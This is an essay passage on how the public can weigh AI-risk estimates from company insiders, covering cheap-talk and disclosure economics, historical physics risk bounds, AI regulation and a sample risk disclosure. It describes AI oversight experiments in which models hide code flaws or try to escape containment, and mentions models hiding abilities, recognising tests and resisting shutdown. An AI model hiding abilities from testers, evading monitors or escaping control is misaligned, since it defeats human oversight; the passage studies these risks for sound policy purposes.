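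Appearing responsible can also be good for business. Anthropic wrote in a draft of the prospectus that building reliable and secure AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it", but conceded that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Its reputation for responsibility seems to be real. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that even Coxon called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and did not think it was cutting corners on safety.

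One way to test for exaggeration is to ask people with less to gain. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, described by Fortune (2026), the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was about this happening because people lost control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10%. The second event is part of the first, so the two answers can't both be right. Many of these researchers also worked in the industry, and the survey's question did not have Hubinger's ten-year limit. Still, his figure is close enough to theirs that something other than a sales motive could explain it.

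### Honest people, selected

A risk estimate can be biased even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose five founders are each considering starting an AI company. The real risk is 10%, and their estimates are 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%, which are correct on average. Each will go ahead only if she thinks the risk is 8% or less. Two of them do, and their average estimate is 4%. The public, hearing from the people who run AI companies, gets an average estimate less than half the real risk, even though all five founders were sincere and none had a general tendency to underestimate. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named a closely related problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the one who acts is likely to be the one who most underestimates the harm.

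Amodei's 25% doesn't look like the estimate of a founder selected for optimism. But people can also differ in how much risk they will tolerate. Someone who puts the danger at 25% and builds AI anyway either accepts far more risk than Scott Aaronson's 2% limit or believes that others would build it more carelessly. Amodei's estimate may be fair, but he is a poor guide to whether the risk is worth taking, because people who would have refused it are less likely to be running AI companies.

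AI safety research attracts people who already think the risk of extinction is relatively high. Someone who puts that risk at 0.01% or less, as Yann LeCun does, has little reason to spend a career preventing it. A company's alignment staff would therefore probably report higher figures than its other engineers even if they all had the same evidence.

### What an unsupported statement can convey

Economists call statements "cheap talk" when the speaker can make them without effort or penalty and hearers can't check them. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such statements can convey when speaker and hearer want different things.

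In a simple version of their model, everyone agrees that the risk lies between 0% and 40%, with every value equally likely, but only the company knows the true value. The public acts on its best estimate. The company wants that estimate to be 4 percentage points too low, and the public knows this.

Exact numbers can't be credible under these conditions. If the public took them at face value, a company that knew the risk was 20% would say 16%. The public would expect this and add 4 points, so the company would say 12%, and so on, until the numbers carried no information about the risk.

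A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the company says only "low" or "high", and the public takes "low" to mean 0% to 28% and "high" to mean 28% to 40%. The public then estimates the risk at 14% when it hears "low" and at 34% when it hears "high". If the company knows the risk is exactly 28%, it wants the public to believe 24%. Both estimates miss that by 10 points, so the company doesn't care which word it uses. It prefers "low" at any lower risk and "high" at any higher risk. The word it prefers is accurate in each case, so the public can believe it.

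| How far below the truth the company wants the public's estimate | Most messages that can be credible |
|---|---|
| Half a percentage point | 6 |
| 2 points | 3 |
| 4 points | 2 |
| 10 points or more | 1, which conveys nothing |

The further the company's interests are from its listeners', the vaguer it has to be to remain credible. In the example with two words, "high" covers 12 points and "low" covers 28, so when a company is known to prefer reassurance, its warnings are more precise than its reassurances. This supports the view that a builder's admission of danger deserves attention.

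However, the public in this model knows which way the company leans. If the company wanted the estimate to be 4 points too high, the boundary would be at 12%, and "high" would imply 26% instead of 34%. People listening to an AI company don't know which way it leans, and the opposing motives don't cancel out. If a chief executive who says 25% is equally likely to have added 10 points or taken 10 off, his real belief is either 15% or 35%. The average is still 25%, but the listener has reason to doubt a number she might otherwise have taken at face value.

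### Facts that tend to come out

Speakers with a stake in the answer are more useful when listeners can check their claims. In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom showed that a seller who can prove facts about a product may end up revealing them all, because buyers treat silence as bad news.

Suppose ten AI companies devote 1%, 2% and so on up to 10% of their research computing to safety. Auditors can confirm the figures, and the public prefers higher ones. If all ten stay silent, people assume the average, 5.5%, so the company at 10% publishes its figure. The average among the silent companies then falls to 5%, so the company at 9% publishes too. This continues until only the company at 1% is left. It gains nothing by publishing, and everyone can guess that it is silent because its figure is the lowest.

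Anthropic disclosed a fact of this kind in September, when it said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July had gone to safety work. It did not disclose in the draft prospectus how much it spends on safety research, according to The Straits Times. By Milgrom's reasoning, investors should suspect that the amount is unimpressive, though a company may also want to hide its budget from rivals. If Anthropic chose the sample week, the 6% figure is weak evidence about the rest of the year.

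Real audiences are less suspicious than the ones in Milgrom's model. In experiments published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people with poor results often withheld them, and that listeners underestimated how bad the withheld results were.

An executive who privately believes the risk of catastrophe is 30% can say 5%, and no auditor can contradict him. An executive who really believes 5% gains nothing by saying so, because listeners can't tell the two apart. Silence is just as hard to interpret. When Demis Hassabis declined to give Lex Fridman a number, listeners could not tell whether he had a high one, a low one or none.

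### How far to move

A listener who can't check a statement can still ask how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false. Say that there are two possibilities, high danger, in which the chance of extinction is 10%, and low danger, in which it is 0.4%. The listener considers them equally likely, so her odds are 1 to 1 and her overall estimate is 5.2%. A speaker then announces "10%". By Bayes' rule,

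odds afterwards = odds before × P(says "10%" | high danger) / P(says "10%" | low danger).

The listener starts with even odds that the danger is high or low. If the speaker would say "10%" with a probability of 60% in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds stay at 1 to 1, and the listener learns nothing. If the speaker would say it with a probability of 60% when the danger is high but only 10% when it is low, the ratio is 6. The odds of high danger become 6 to 1, which is a probability of 6/7, or about 86%, and her estimate of the chance of extinction rises to about 8.6%.

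She may not know which kind of speaker he is. If there is a 20% chance that he is the first kind, who is equally likely to say "10%" whether the danger is high or low, the probability of hearing it when the danger is low is 0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 10% = 20%. The ratio falls from 6 to 3, and the probability of high danger is 75%. If there is an even chance that he is the first kind, the probability of high danger is only 63%. A modest suspicion that the statement is marketing therefore makes it much weaker evidence of high danger.

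The ratio can also be low for a speaker known to be sincere, because he might not notice if he were wrong. A researcher might always say what he believes, and have a 60% chance of believing "10%" if the danger is high but still a 30% chance if it is low, because the arguments are persuasive or his friends believe it. Then the ratio is 2, and his statement raises the probability of high danger only from one-half to two-thirds.

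### An employee, a researcher and a chief executive

Coxon gave up a job and some equity, which is more than most people give up to state an opinion. Someone who privately thought the danger was small would seldom do that for publicity. He also praised Anthropic as the more responsible company, which makes it less likely that he was acting on a grudge.

But listeners heard from Coxon because he was the one who resigned. A hypothetical company has 2,000 employees, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming frightened enough to resign in public if the danger is low, and a 1 in 200 chance if it is high. A randomly chosen employee would be five times as likely to resign if the danger were high. Journalists, however, report on whoever leaves, and the chance that at least one employee does so is 86% if the danger is low and almost 100% if it is high. The ratio between those chances is less than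 1.2, so learning that someone had resigned would raise a 50% probability of high danger to only about 54%. Ten resignations would be much stronger evidence, because the expected number is two if the danger is low and ten if it is high.

This problem affects Hubinger less, because Anthropic has far fewer people in charge of alignment research than employees. He gave up less than Coxon because he kept his job, but he contradicted the reassurance his employer might have preferred to offer. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company responded to the posts by praising its safeguards, which counts against the theory that it had arranged the alarm. Hubinger also called the existing models low-risk, which would have been unwise if he were trying to promote Anthropic's products, since those are the models it sells.

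So Hubinger's post is considerably more likely to be sincere than to be marketing. The ratio is still hard to judge, because someone who leads alignment research probably took the danger seriously before he saw the company's unreleased models. To know how much his 10% should change their views, listeners would need to know what he believed five years earlier and what has changed his mind since.

Samuel Marks added his warning in a personal capacity, bringing the total to three. Together the warnings are stronger evidence than one alone, but they were not independent, because Hubinger and Marks were responding to a colleague and all three had worked among the same people and models. The combined ratio is therefore far below the 6 × 6 × 6, or 216, that three independent warnings with a ratio of 6 each would give.

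Amodei's figure is the hardest to interpret. He gains if investors think his models are powerful, and he loses if legislators think they should be illegal. He gave his range of 10% to 25% in 2023, long before the share sale, and in the same year he signed a public statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. This consistency is some evidence that he isn't adjusting the figure to suit each audience. His company's conduct doesn't help a listener decide whether he is sincere. In September it released a new version of its Opus model ten days after he had published an essay calling for a slower pace at the frontier. A cynic would expect that, but the release is also what one would expect if Amodei were frightened and thought that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a rival.

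### One company in three settings

Amodei gave his 25% in a conference interview, and Hubinger posted his "more than 10%" on X. The prospectus is the company's most formal statement and its least definite. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), its central sentence states that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators and others, that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

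That sentence would be true even if the concerns were groundless, since it states only that people have raised them. It contains no probability. ABC News, Nolan, The Straits Times and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, quote other warnings about catastrophe from the prospectus and its draft, and none of those contains a probability either. The 10% to 25% that Nolan places beside these warnings is Amodei's own figure.

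Legal liability explains much of the difference. The company's officers and directors sign the prospectus and can face lawsuits if it leaves out something important. An unnecessary warning does them almost no harm, but a future plaintiff could use a stated probability against them. Their safest course is to mention every danger and quantify as little as possible, whether they privately put the risk at 0.1% or 30%.

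For that reason the warning is weak evidence of danger, though not worthless. Finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common in such documents. But Anthropic's list is unusually long. It took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the draft's main body, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. A company that saw no real risk of extinction could probably have written less about it.

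Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk in its prospectus only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it downplays the danger a good deal to sound like a normal company. This counts against the marketing theory, because if fear of extinction helped sell shares, the company should have emphasized it most when selling them. But its lawyers may have toned the language down, so the prospectus doesn't refute the theory.

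Hubinger's post suggests that nobody yet knows what appropriate safeguards for superintelligence would be, though someone who read only the prospectus's central sentence might conclude that such safeguards would solve the problem. The company comes closer to admitting this gap elsewhere in the prospectus. Mills quotes it as saying that its models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. It also wrote in the draft that models may be aware of its tests, which would limit how well it can judge their safety. According to Nolan, the company warned that a catastrophe might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

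These admissions help a reader in a way that the two percentages don't, because an outside expert can look for evidence that models recognise when someone is testing them and ask what the company is doing about it. The prospectus gives many reasons but no probability, so a member of the public would have to combine them with Hubinger's 10%, for which he gave hardly any reasons. She wouldn't know whether he arrived at that figure for the reasons his company gave to investors.

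### Three in a million

Before AI, the best-known estimate of the probability of destroying the world came from physicists working on the atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might fuse nitrogen in the air and ignite the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, took the possibility seriously, and the physicists' calculations reassured them. On 16 July 1945 they exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico.

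The figure "three in a million" comes from Compton's interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, published in 1959. By her account, he had decided not to go ahead if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculation gave slightly less. Later writers often quoted Compton's limit as the physicists' estimate. Hans Bethe, who had done some of the calculations, wrote in 1976 that there had never been any such probability, because the reaction was impossible.

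The surviving technical report gives no probability either. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed it in 1946, a year after the test. They compared the energy released by burning nitrogen with the energy lost as radiation, and found that the losses always exceeded the gains, so a fire could not sustain itself. They considered it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

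Someone who in 1945 had heard only "less than three in a million" would have been poorly informed. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that limit allows for almost 7,000 expected deaths, and the person who set it was in charge of part of the project. The physicists' argument was much better evidence than the number. Another physicist could check each step, regardless of Teller's interest in building bigger bombs, but the public could not because the work was secret. People who lived near the test site did not even know a test was planned.

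### Safety bounds written for a laboratory

In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York would create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert the whole Earth into more of the same. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to examine the danger. One of them, Wit Busza, led an experiment at the collider. The four rejected the possibility on theoretical grounds and used the Moon's survival under cosmic rays to put upper bounds on the risk. Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory that was building the Large Hadron Collider, published their own bound of 2 in 100 million.

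In a 2004 paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*, the physicist Adrian Kent argued that people had wrongly presented these bounds as reassuring, though he did not accuse anyone of falsifying them. With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million allows for 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious bound from Brookhaven's review allowed for 60,000. No regulator would approve an ordinary experiment that might be expected to kill 120 people. Kent calculated that the bound would have to be far smaller to be consistent with existing radiation policy, even without counting the lives of future generations.

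Kent's critique does not show that the collider was dangerous. The theoretical arguments for its safety were strong, and it ran for more than two decades without harm, though it would very probably have done so even if the risk had been 1 in 1,000. The laboratories' interest may have affected their judgement of how small a risk had to be before they could stop worrying. Compton had also set his own limit, and by Buck's account the calculated risk fell just inside it. Kent recommended that people agree on an acceptable bound before anyone calculates the risk, and that experts with no stake in the experiment take part in the debate.

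The same could happen with AI. Even if Hubinger's estimate is honest, his company might be the wrong body to decide whether a 10% or 1% risk is low enough to continue. The physicists' critics at least knew to adjust the risk estimates upward, because no laboratory had a motive to exaggerate the chance that its own machine would destroy the world.

### When people know about the conflict

A common remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Listeners who know that a speaker stands to gain can discount what he says. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with jars of coins.

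Some participants estimated how much money was in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Others, who could examine it closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were accurate, while the rest earned more if the estimates were high. Half of the advisers who gained from high estimates had this incentive disclosed to the people they advised.

| Advisers' incentive | Average advice | Average estimate after hearing it |
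|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | About $16 | About $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure made the advice worse, raising it by about $4. People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by only $2 or $3 more than those who didn't, so their estimates were higher than if nobody had told them. Cain and his colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and some felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

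Students guessing at coins for small sums may not behave like researchers talking about extinction, who have reputations and consciences to consider. But the participants had an easier task than the public has in judging a p(doom), because they knew that the advisers wanted high estimates, and they still did not correct enough. If Hubinger had ended his post by mentioning that his employer was about to sell shares, readers would have learned something relevant, but they would not have known whether to move his 10% up or down, or by how much.

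Disclosure can also put pressure on the people it is meant to protect. In 2013 Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported that people trusted an adviser less after he disclosed a conflict of interest but were more likely to follow his advice, partly because refusing would suggest they thought he was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. Someone reading a post on her phone can already decide in private, but she can't change her mind later if the company has already gone ahead.

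## What a disclosure would have to contain

People who learn of a speaker's interest still don't know which way to correct his figure. They would depend less on his motives if he gave them enough to judge the figure for themselves. Suppose a company wants to train a superintelligent system and, instead of posting a percentage, publishes a document for the people who would bear the risk. To inform their consent, it would have to contain ten things:

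1. The event, the period and the condition. Without them, two people can accept the same percentage and agree to different risks.
2. A range, and the evidence that would move the estimate. People who mind unknown odds need the range, and everyone needs to know whether waiting would teach them anything.
3. The past cases and models behind the estimate. Readers who would have chosen different ones can then adjust it.
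4. The estimates of informed people who disagree. Otherwise nobody can tell a consensus from one person's opinion.
5. The risk of the alternatives, including delay. A 10% risk may be worth taking if the alternative is 12%, but not if it is 1%.
6. Who benefits and who bears the loss. People may accept a risk for their own sake that they would refuse to run for someone else's profit.
7. The speaker's interests. Readers can then look harder at whichever claims suit him.
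8. Who checked the work, who paid them and what they had access to. Most readers can't check it themselves.
9. What remains unknown. A reader may take silence about a danger to mean that someone has ruled it out.
10. When the authors will revise it. People who accepted an old estimate may not accept a new one.

The list doesn't require a company to know more than it does. If nobody has estimated the risk of waiting, the company can say so, just as researchers tell volunteers when they have no data on a drug.

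### Forms that people already use

Clinical consent forms are best at describing alternatives. American rules for medical research require them to describe foreseeable risks, possible benefits and other available treatments, and since 2019 to open with a short summary of the key information. But the forms rarely explain where a percentage comes from or whether other doctors would give a different one. Patients can usually accept this omission because the percentage is based on counted cases and they can question the doctor.

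A share prospectus has more legal force. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if its prospectus leaves out a material fact, even if the omission was an honest mistake. Directors and auditors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a reason to investigate. The liability also encourages long lists of dangers without probabilities, like the one Anthropic published. And the law gives a claim only to people who buy the shares, not to others who would die in the same catastrophe.

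The United Nations' climate panel rates likelihood and confidence separately. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very unlikely" means 10% at most. Confidence runs from very low to very high, depending on how good the evidence is and how much the experts agree. In its 2014 report, the panel told readers to assume high confidence wherever it gave a likelihood without a confidence rating. By that convention, readers would assume far more confidence in Hubinger's figure than he probably meant to express. "More than 10%, low confidence" would be closer to his meaning.

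Probabilistic risk assessment, the method of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, shows readers how an estimate fits together. Suppose a pipe leaks once in 100 years, the backup pump fails one time in 100, and the operator misses the alarm one time in 10. The chance of an accident is then

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000 a year.

A reader who thinks a tired operator would miss the alarm half the time can change that one number and get 1 in 20,000. In 1990, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a successor to the 1975 study, with much more attention to uncertainty. For faults inside the Surry plant in Virginia, it put the chance of core damage at about 4 in 100,000 a year, with a 90% range from roughly 0.7 to 13 in 100,000.

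This method would be harder to apply to AI. Engineers know how often pumps fail because many pumps have failed. A company could draw a similar chain for superintelligence, in which a system acquires a harmful goal, hides it from tests and then prevents anyone from shutting it down. But the company would have to guess the probability of every link.

| Item | Clinical consent form | Share prospectus | Climate panel | Nuclear risk assessment |
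|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event, period, condition | Harms, often without a period | Harms only | Yes | Yes |
| Range and what would move it | Sometimes a range | No | Range and confidence | Yes |
| Past cases and models | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Dissenting estimates | No | No | Degree of agreement | Sometimes, in reviews |
| Risk of the alternatives | Yes | No | Yes, as scenarios | Sometimes |
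| Who gains and who loses | For the patient | For investors | Partly | No |
| Speaker's interests | Sometimes | Yes | Not beside each finding | No |
| Who checked | Ethics committee, in research | Auditors, for the accounts | Outside experts and governments | Other engineers |
| What remains unknown | Sometimes | In general terms | Yes | Partly |
| Revision | If new findings emerge | Regular company reports | Every few years | When the plant changes |

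### What AI rules require now

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, was designed to regulate lightly. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee described the bill as much narrower than the one Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted law, which places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require a probability or a range. It also does not require outside review, so a company could comply by reporting that no outsider took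 part.

The law also defines catastrophic risk very broadly. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through an AI-assisted weapon, an unsupervised crime or cyberattack by the AI, or the AI's escape from control. A summary could therefore discuss "catastrophic risk" without distinguishing an incident that kills 60 people from one that kills everyone.

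SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters because a dangerous system might never reach customers. But companies send their assessments of the risk from these models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the law exempts the assessments from public records requests. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law's framework foundational but limited, and asks whether rules built on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

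The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires more. Companies can sign it as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, including the risk of losing control of a model. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate". It has to draw on scenarios, tests of the model and what the company learns after release, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

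The code also has good provisions on revision. A company must explain why it considers a risk acceptable and when that explanation would no longer hold. It must normally update its report on its most capable models at least every six months. Independent evaluators must test each model unless it is as safe as one the company has already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

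Signatories must estimate when they will build a model in a higher risk tier and set out the assumptions and uncertainties behind those estimates. Samwald and colleagues suggest time ranges or probability distributions for these dates, but the code requires no range for the risk itself. The full reports go to the European AI Office. The public gets a summary, without sensitive commercial details, only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

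Companies can also volunteer more than the rules demand. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. The company called the risk very low but not completely negligible, and argued for that conclusion at length. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the report and broadly agreed.

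| Instrument | Probability | Range | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not required | Not required | Not required, but companies must state how far outsiders took part |
| EU code of practice | Required, though a word will do | Not required for the risk itself | Required, with two exceptions |
| Anthropic's pilot report | In words only | None | Yes, voluntarily |

California's law, the EU code and company risk reports deal mainly with models that exist or are nearly ready, but Hubinger worries about later ones. Companies that sign the EU code are asked for their plans for the next six months and when they expect to build riskier models, but his estimate covered ten years. A company could obey California's law, sign the EU code and publish a careful risk report without telling anyone that the head of its alignment research puts the chance of extinction above 10%.

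Rules against misleading statements might close part of this gap. SB 53 bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Few companies would dare to publish an estimate without this exemption, but the exemption also makes an honest guess hard to challenge, even a poor one.

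The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has also begun investigating the companies. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported the investigation in September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the public had not known about. In October, Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency had demanded documents about recent safety incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand ran to more than 50 pages and also covered safeguards and marketing materials.

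The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, which is close to the test courts apply to doctors. This standard could catch a company that advertised safeguards that were failing according to its own records. No record could prove that an estimate of a 10% chance of extinction is false, but internal documents could show whether executives gave the public a lower figure than they gave one another, as Coxon's account of private fears would suggest.

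### The Compton constant

In May 2025, Max Tegmark proposed that companies should have to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a very powerful AI. He named it after the physicist who assessed the risk of igniting the atmosphere. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark's own calculation gave 90%, and he wanted several companies to agree on a figure because he thought that would create the political will for global safety rules.

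He and three students had described a method in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). They had AI models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. In one game, a model hides a flaw in a computer program and a supervisor looks for it. In another, a model tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months, while a supervisor tries to contain it and a third model decides what happens.

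They used the results to estimate how often weaker models could successfully supervise a model rated 400 points higher on a scale like the one for chess, where a player with that advantage scores about ten points in eleven games on average. Supervision succeeded 9.4% of the time in the escape game, 10% with the hidden flaws, 13.5% in a game of bluffing and 51.7% in a debate. If these rates matched the chance of keeping control of a real superintelligence, the Compton constant would be between 48% and 91%, depending on the game. Tegmark's 90% is close to what three of the four games imply. The debate result is hardly more reassuring, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

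The answer therefore depends on which game is most like reality, whether the trends continue beyond the models in the experiment, and whether failures at different stages of supervision are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge such limits, noting for instance that a model playing the part of an escaping AI is very different from an AI escaping. But the newspaper's readers learned only that Tegmark had made calculations like Compton's and got 90%.

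Readers can thus miss the assumptions behind a calculated number as easily as those behind a guess. They may even miss them more easily, because they know that a guess depends on who makes it but expect a calculation to come out the same for everyone. Tegmark could fairly reply that anyone can read the paper, choose a different game and repeat the calculation, which nobody can do with a hunch. That is a good reason to want the calculation, but a company that published only the result would give readers no more to check than Hubinger did.

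Even a correct Compton constant would leave out how often people take the risk, which accumulates as it does over repeated releases. Engels and colleagues therefore also want estimates of how often the danger arises. If the chance of losing control is 10% each time, the chance of still having control falls to 50% after about 6.6 occurrences, which would take more than six years if the danger arose once a year but less than seven months if it arose every month.

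The constant is named after Compton's odds, which published accounts report with figures that differ by a factor of up to about 90. The Guardian and Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* give slightly less than one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives three in a million, and Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give three in 100,000.

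### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

A company might worry that people won't trust a document full of ranges and doubts. In 2020 the psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues published five experiments on this concern, with a total of 5,780 participants. In one, some people read that unemployment in the UK had fallen by 116,000. Others also saw either a range, from 17,000 to 215,000, or a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

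People noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range did little to reduce their trust in the figure or its source. Stating the uncertainty in words reduced trust more, though still not by much. An experiment on the BBC News website, with people reading a real news story, had similar results. In 2023 John Kerr, van der Bles and others reported an international study in which a numerical range again did little to reduce trust.

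Unemployment is an easier subject than extinction, however, because a true figure exists, statisticians measure it, and the source has no financial stake in it. A closer comparison may be a pair of experiments on COVID-19 that Claudia Schneider and colleagues published in 2021. People who learned that the evidence behind a claim was of low quality trusted the claim less than people who heard nothing about its quality. Those who heard nothing had trusted the claim more than weak evidence justifies, so the drop in trust is not a good reason for a company to keep quiet about weak evidence, though a company might see it as one.

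A change in people's estimates does not show that they have understood the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a Harvard audience that heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and then a moderated conversation and questions. The audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

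The 20-point rise comes partly from the form of the survey. People chose from seven bands, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports that the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9% and that 61% of people didn't change their answer. The question also included the assumption that nobody outside the companies would do much to restrain them, and a headline about the 70% could easily leave that out.

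The study covers only 89 of about 180 people who had chosen to attend, Soares was one of its two authors, and there was no comparison group. Some people may have felt they ought to raise their estimates after hearing him. Still, the results suggest that newcomers are easier to persuade. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. The newcomers also became more confident after only about an hour on a question on which people who have studied it for years disagree. The event did not test whether stating the uncertainty more clearly would have changed these results.

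### A specimen

Suppose that in March 2027 a company called Northgate asks the public to let it train a system called Atlas. It could post the single sentence "There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone," or it could publish this page.

| Item | Northgate's disclosure (all names and numbers are invented) |
|---|---|
| Event, period, condition | AI from any developer kills every human by the end of 2050, if Northgate starts training Atlas in June 2027 and other developers carry on as planned. |
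| Estimate | 10%, low confidence. If today's training methods also work on systems more capable than people (75% likely), the risk is 2%. If they don't (25% likely), it is 34%. |
| What would move it | A test of those methods in November 2027. Northgate gives itself a 75% chance of passing. A pass would lower the estimate to about 5%, and a failure would raise it to about 24%. |
| Basis | The judgement of 12 staff. This event has no past cases. They relied mainly on tests of 40 smaller models, three of which hid an ability from the testers. |
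| Dissent | Individual staff estimates run from 0.5% to 60%. The median of an outside panel is 3%. |
| Alternatives | If only Northgate stops, 9%. If every developer waits five years, 4%, plus 0.2% from other disasters that AI might have prevented. |
| Gains and losses | Shareholders would profit, and patients might get new drugs sooner. Everyone bears the risk, including people with no shares and no vote. |
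| Interests | Northgate expects to raise $20 billion if it goes ahead. Nine of the 12 staff own shares. The three who don't gave a median of 15%. |
| Outside check | Six university researchers, with funding from a regulator, repeated ten of the 40 tests and got the same results. They thought 34% was too high. |
| Unknown | Whether models recognise these tests, whether results from smaller models apply to Atlas, and how to check a system more capable than its testers. |
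| Revision | 1 December 2027, or within 14 days of a serious incident. Old versions stay online. |

The two versions give the same overall probability, but they could lead a reader to different decisions. For example, a voter who would accept a risk of up to 5% will probably want to stop Northgate if she hears only the 10% figure. The full page shows that stopping Northgate alone would lower the risk only from 10% to 9%, while a five-year delay by every developer would lower it to 4.2%. Only the delay meets her limit, so she has more reason to campaign for an international agreement than for a ban on one company.

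She can also see that Northgate plans to start training five months before a test whose result could halve its risk estimate or more than double it. She might reasonably ask why training can't wait. If she thinks the outside panel is right, or that today's methods are less likely to work than Northgate believes, she can recalculate the risk herself. If she gives the methods even odds of working, for example, the risk would be 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 34% = 18%. The page would help her decide what to demand, though it would not give her the power to refuse the risk by herself.

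The 2050 deadline also matters. With a deadline of 2036, a five-year delay would look safer than it is, because it would push some of the danger past that date. It would be better for the regulator's researchers to write the entry on interests, since people who disclose their own conflicts may exaggerate more and put more pressure on their audience.

### Whether anyone would read it

Most people don't read long documents about risk. The communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Its terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this and another alarming clause. According to CBS News, nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page prospectus is about risk, and few members of the public have probably read even that part.

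This is a good objection to long documents, but the specimen fits on a page. If readers will look at only three lines, the event, the estimate with its range, and the alternatives should come first. Those lines come close to what Tom Dougherty thinks people must understand to give valid consent. A company could show a draft to a few hundred people, ask them what it means, and rewrite it if many believe, for example, that the 34% is the overall risk.

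People who never see the page could still benefit from it, because journalists, rival scientists, campaigners and the company's own staff would read it. They might quote it badly, as several did with Hubinger's post, but anyone could then correct them by citing the page, which nobody could do with Amodei's 25% because it was undefined.

But a newspaper summary doesn't guarantee that voters understand the risk. If a survey found that most voters still thought the 10% came from counting past cases, the company would have met its duty to disclose by publishing the page, but the voters' consent would not be informed.

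### The danger of looking thorough

The arithmetic on Northgate's page works out, although every number is made up. A real company could produce an equally tidy page from 12 people's hunches. Readers might trust that page more than they would trust a researcher who said "I'd guess 10%, but I really don't know", and then the longer document would mislead them more.

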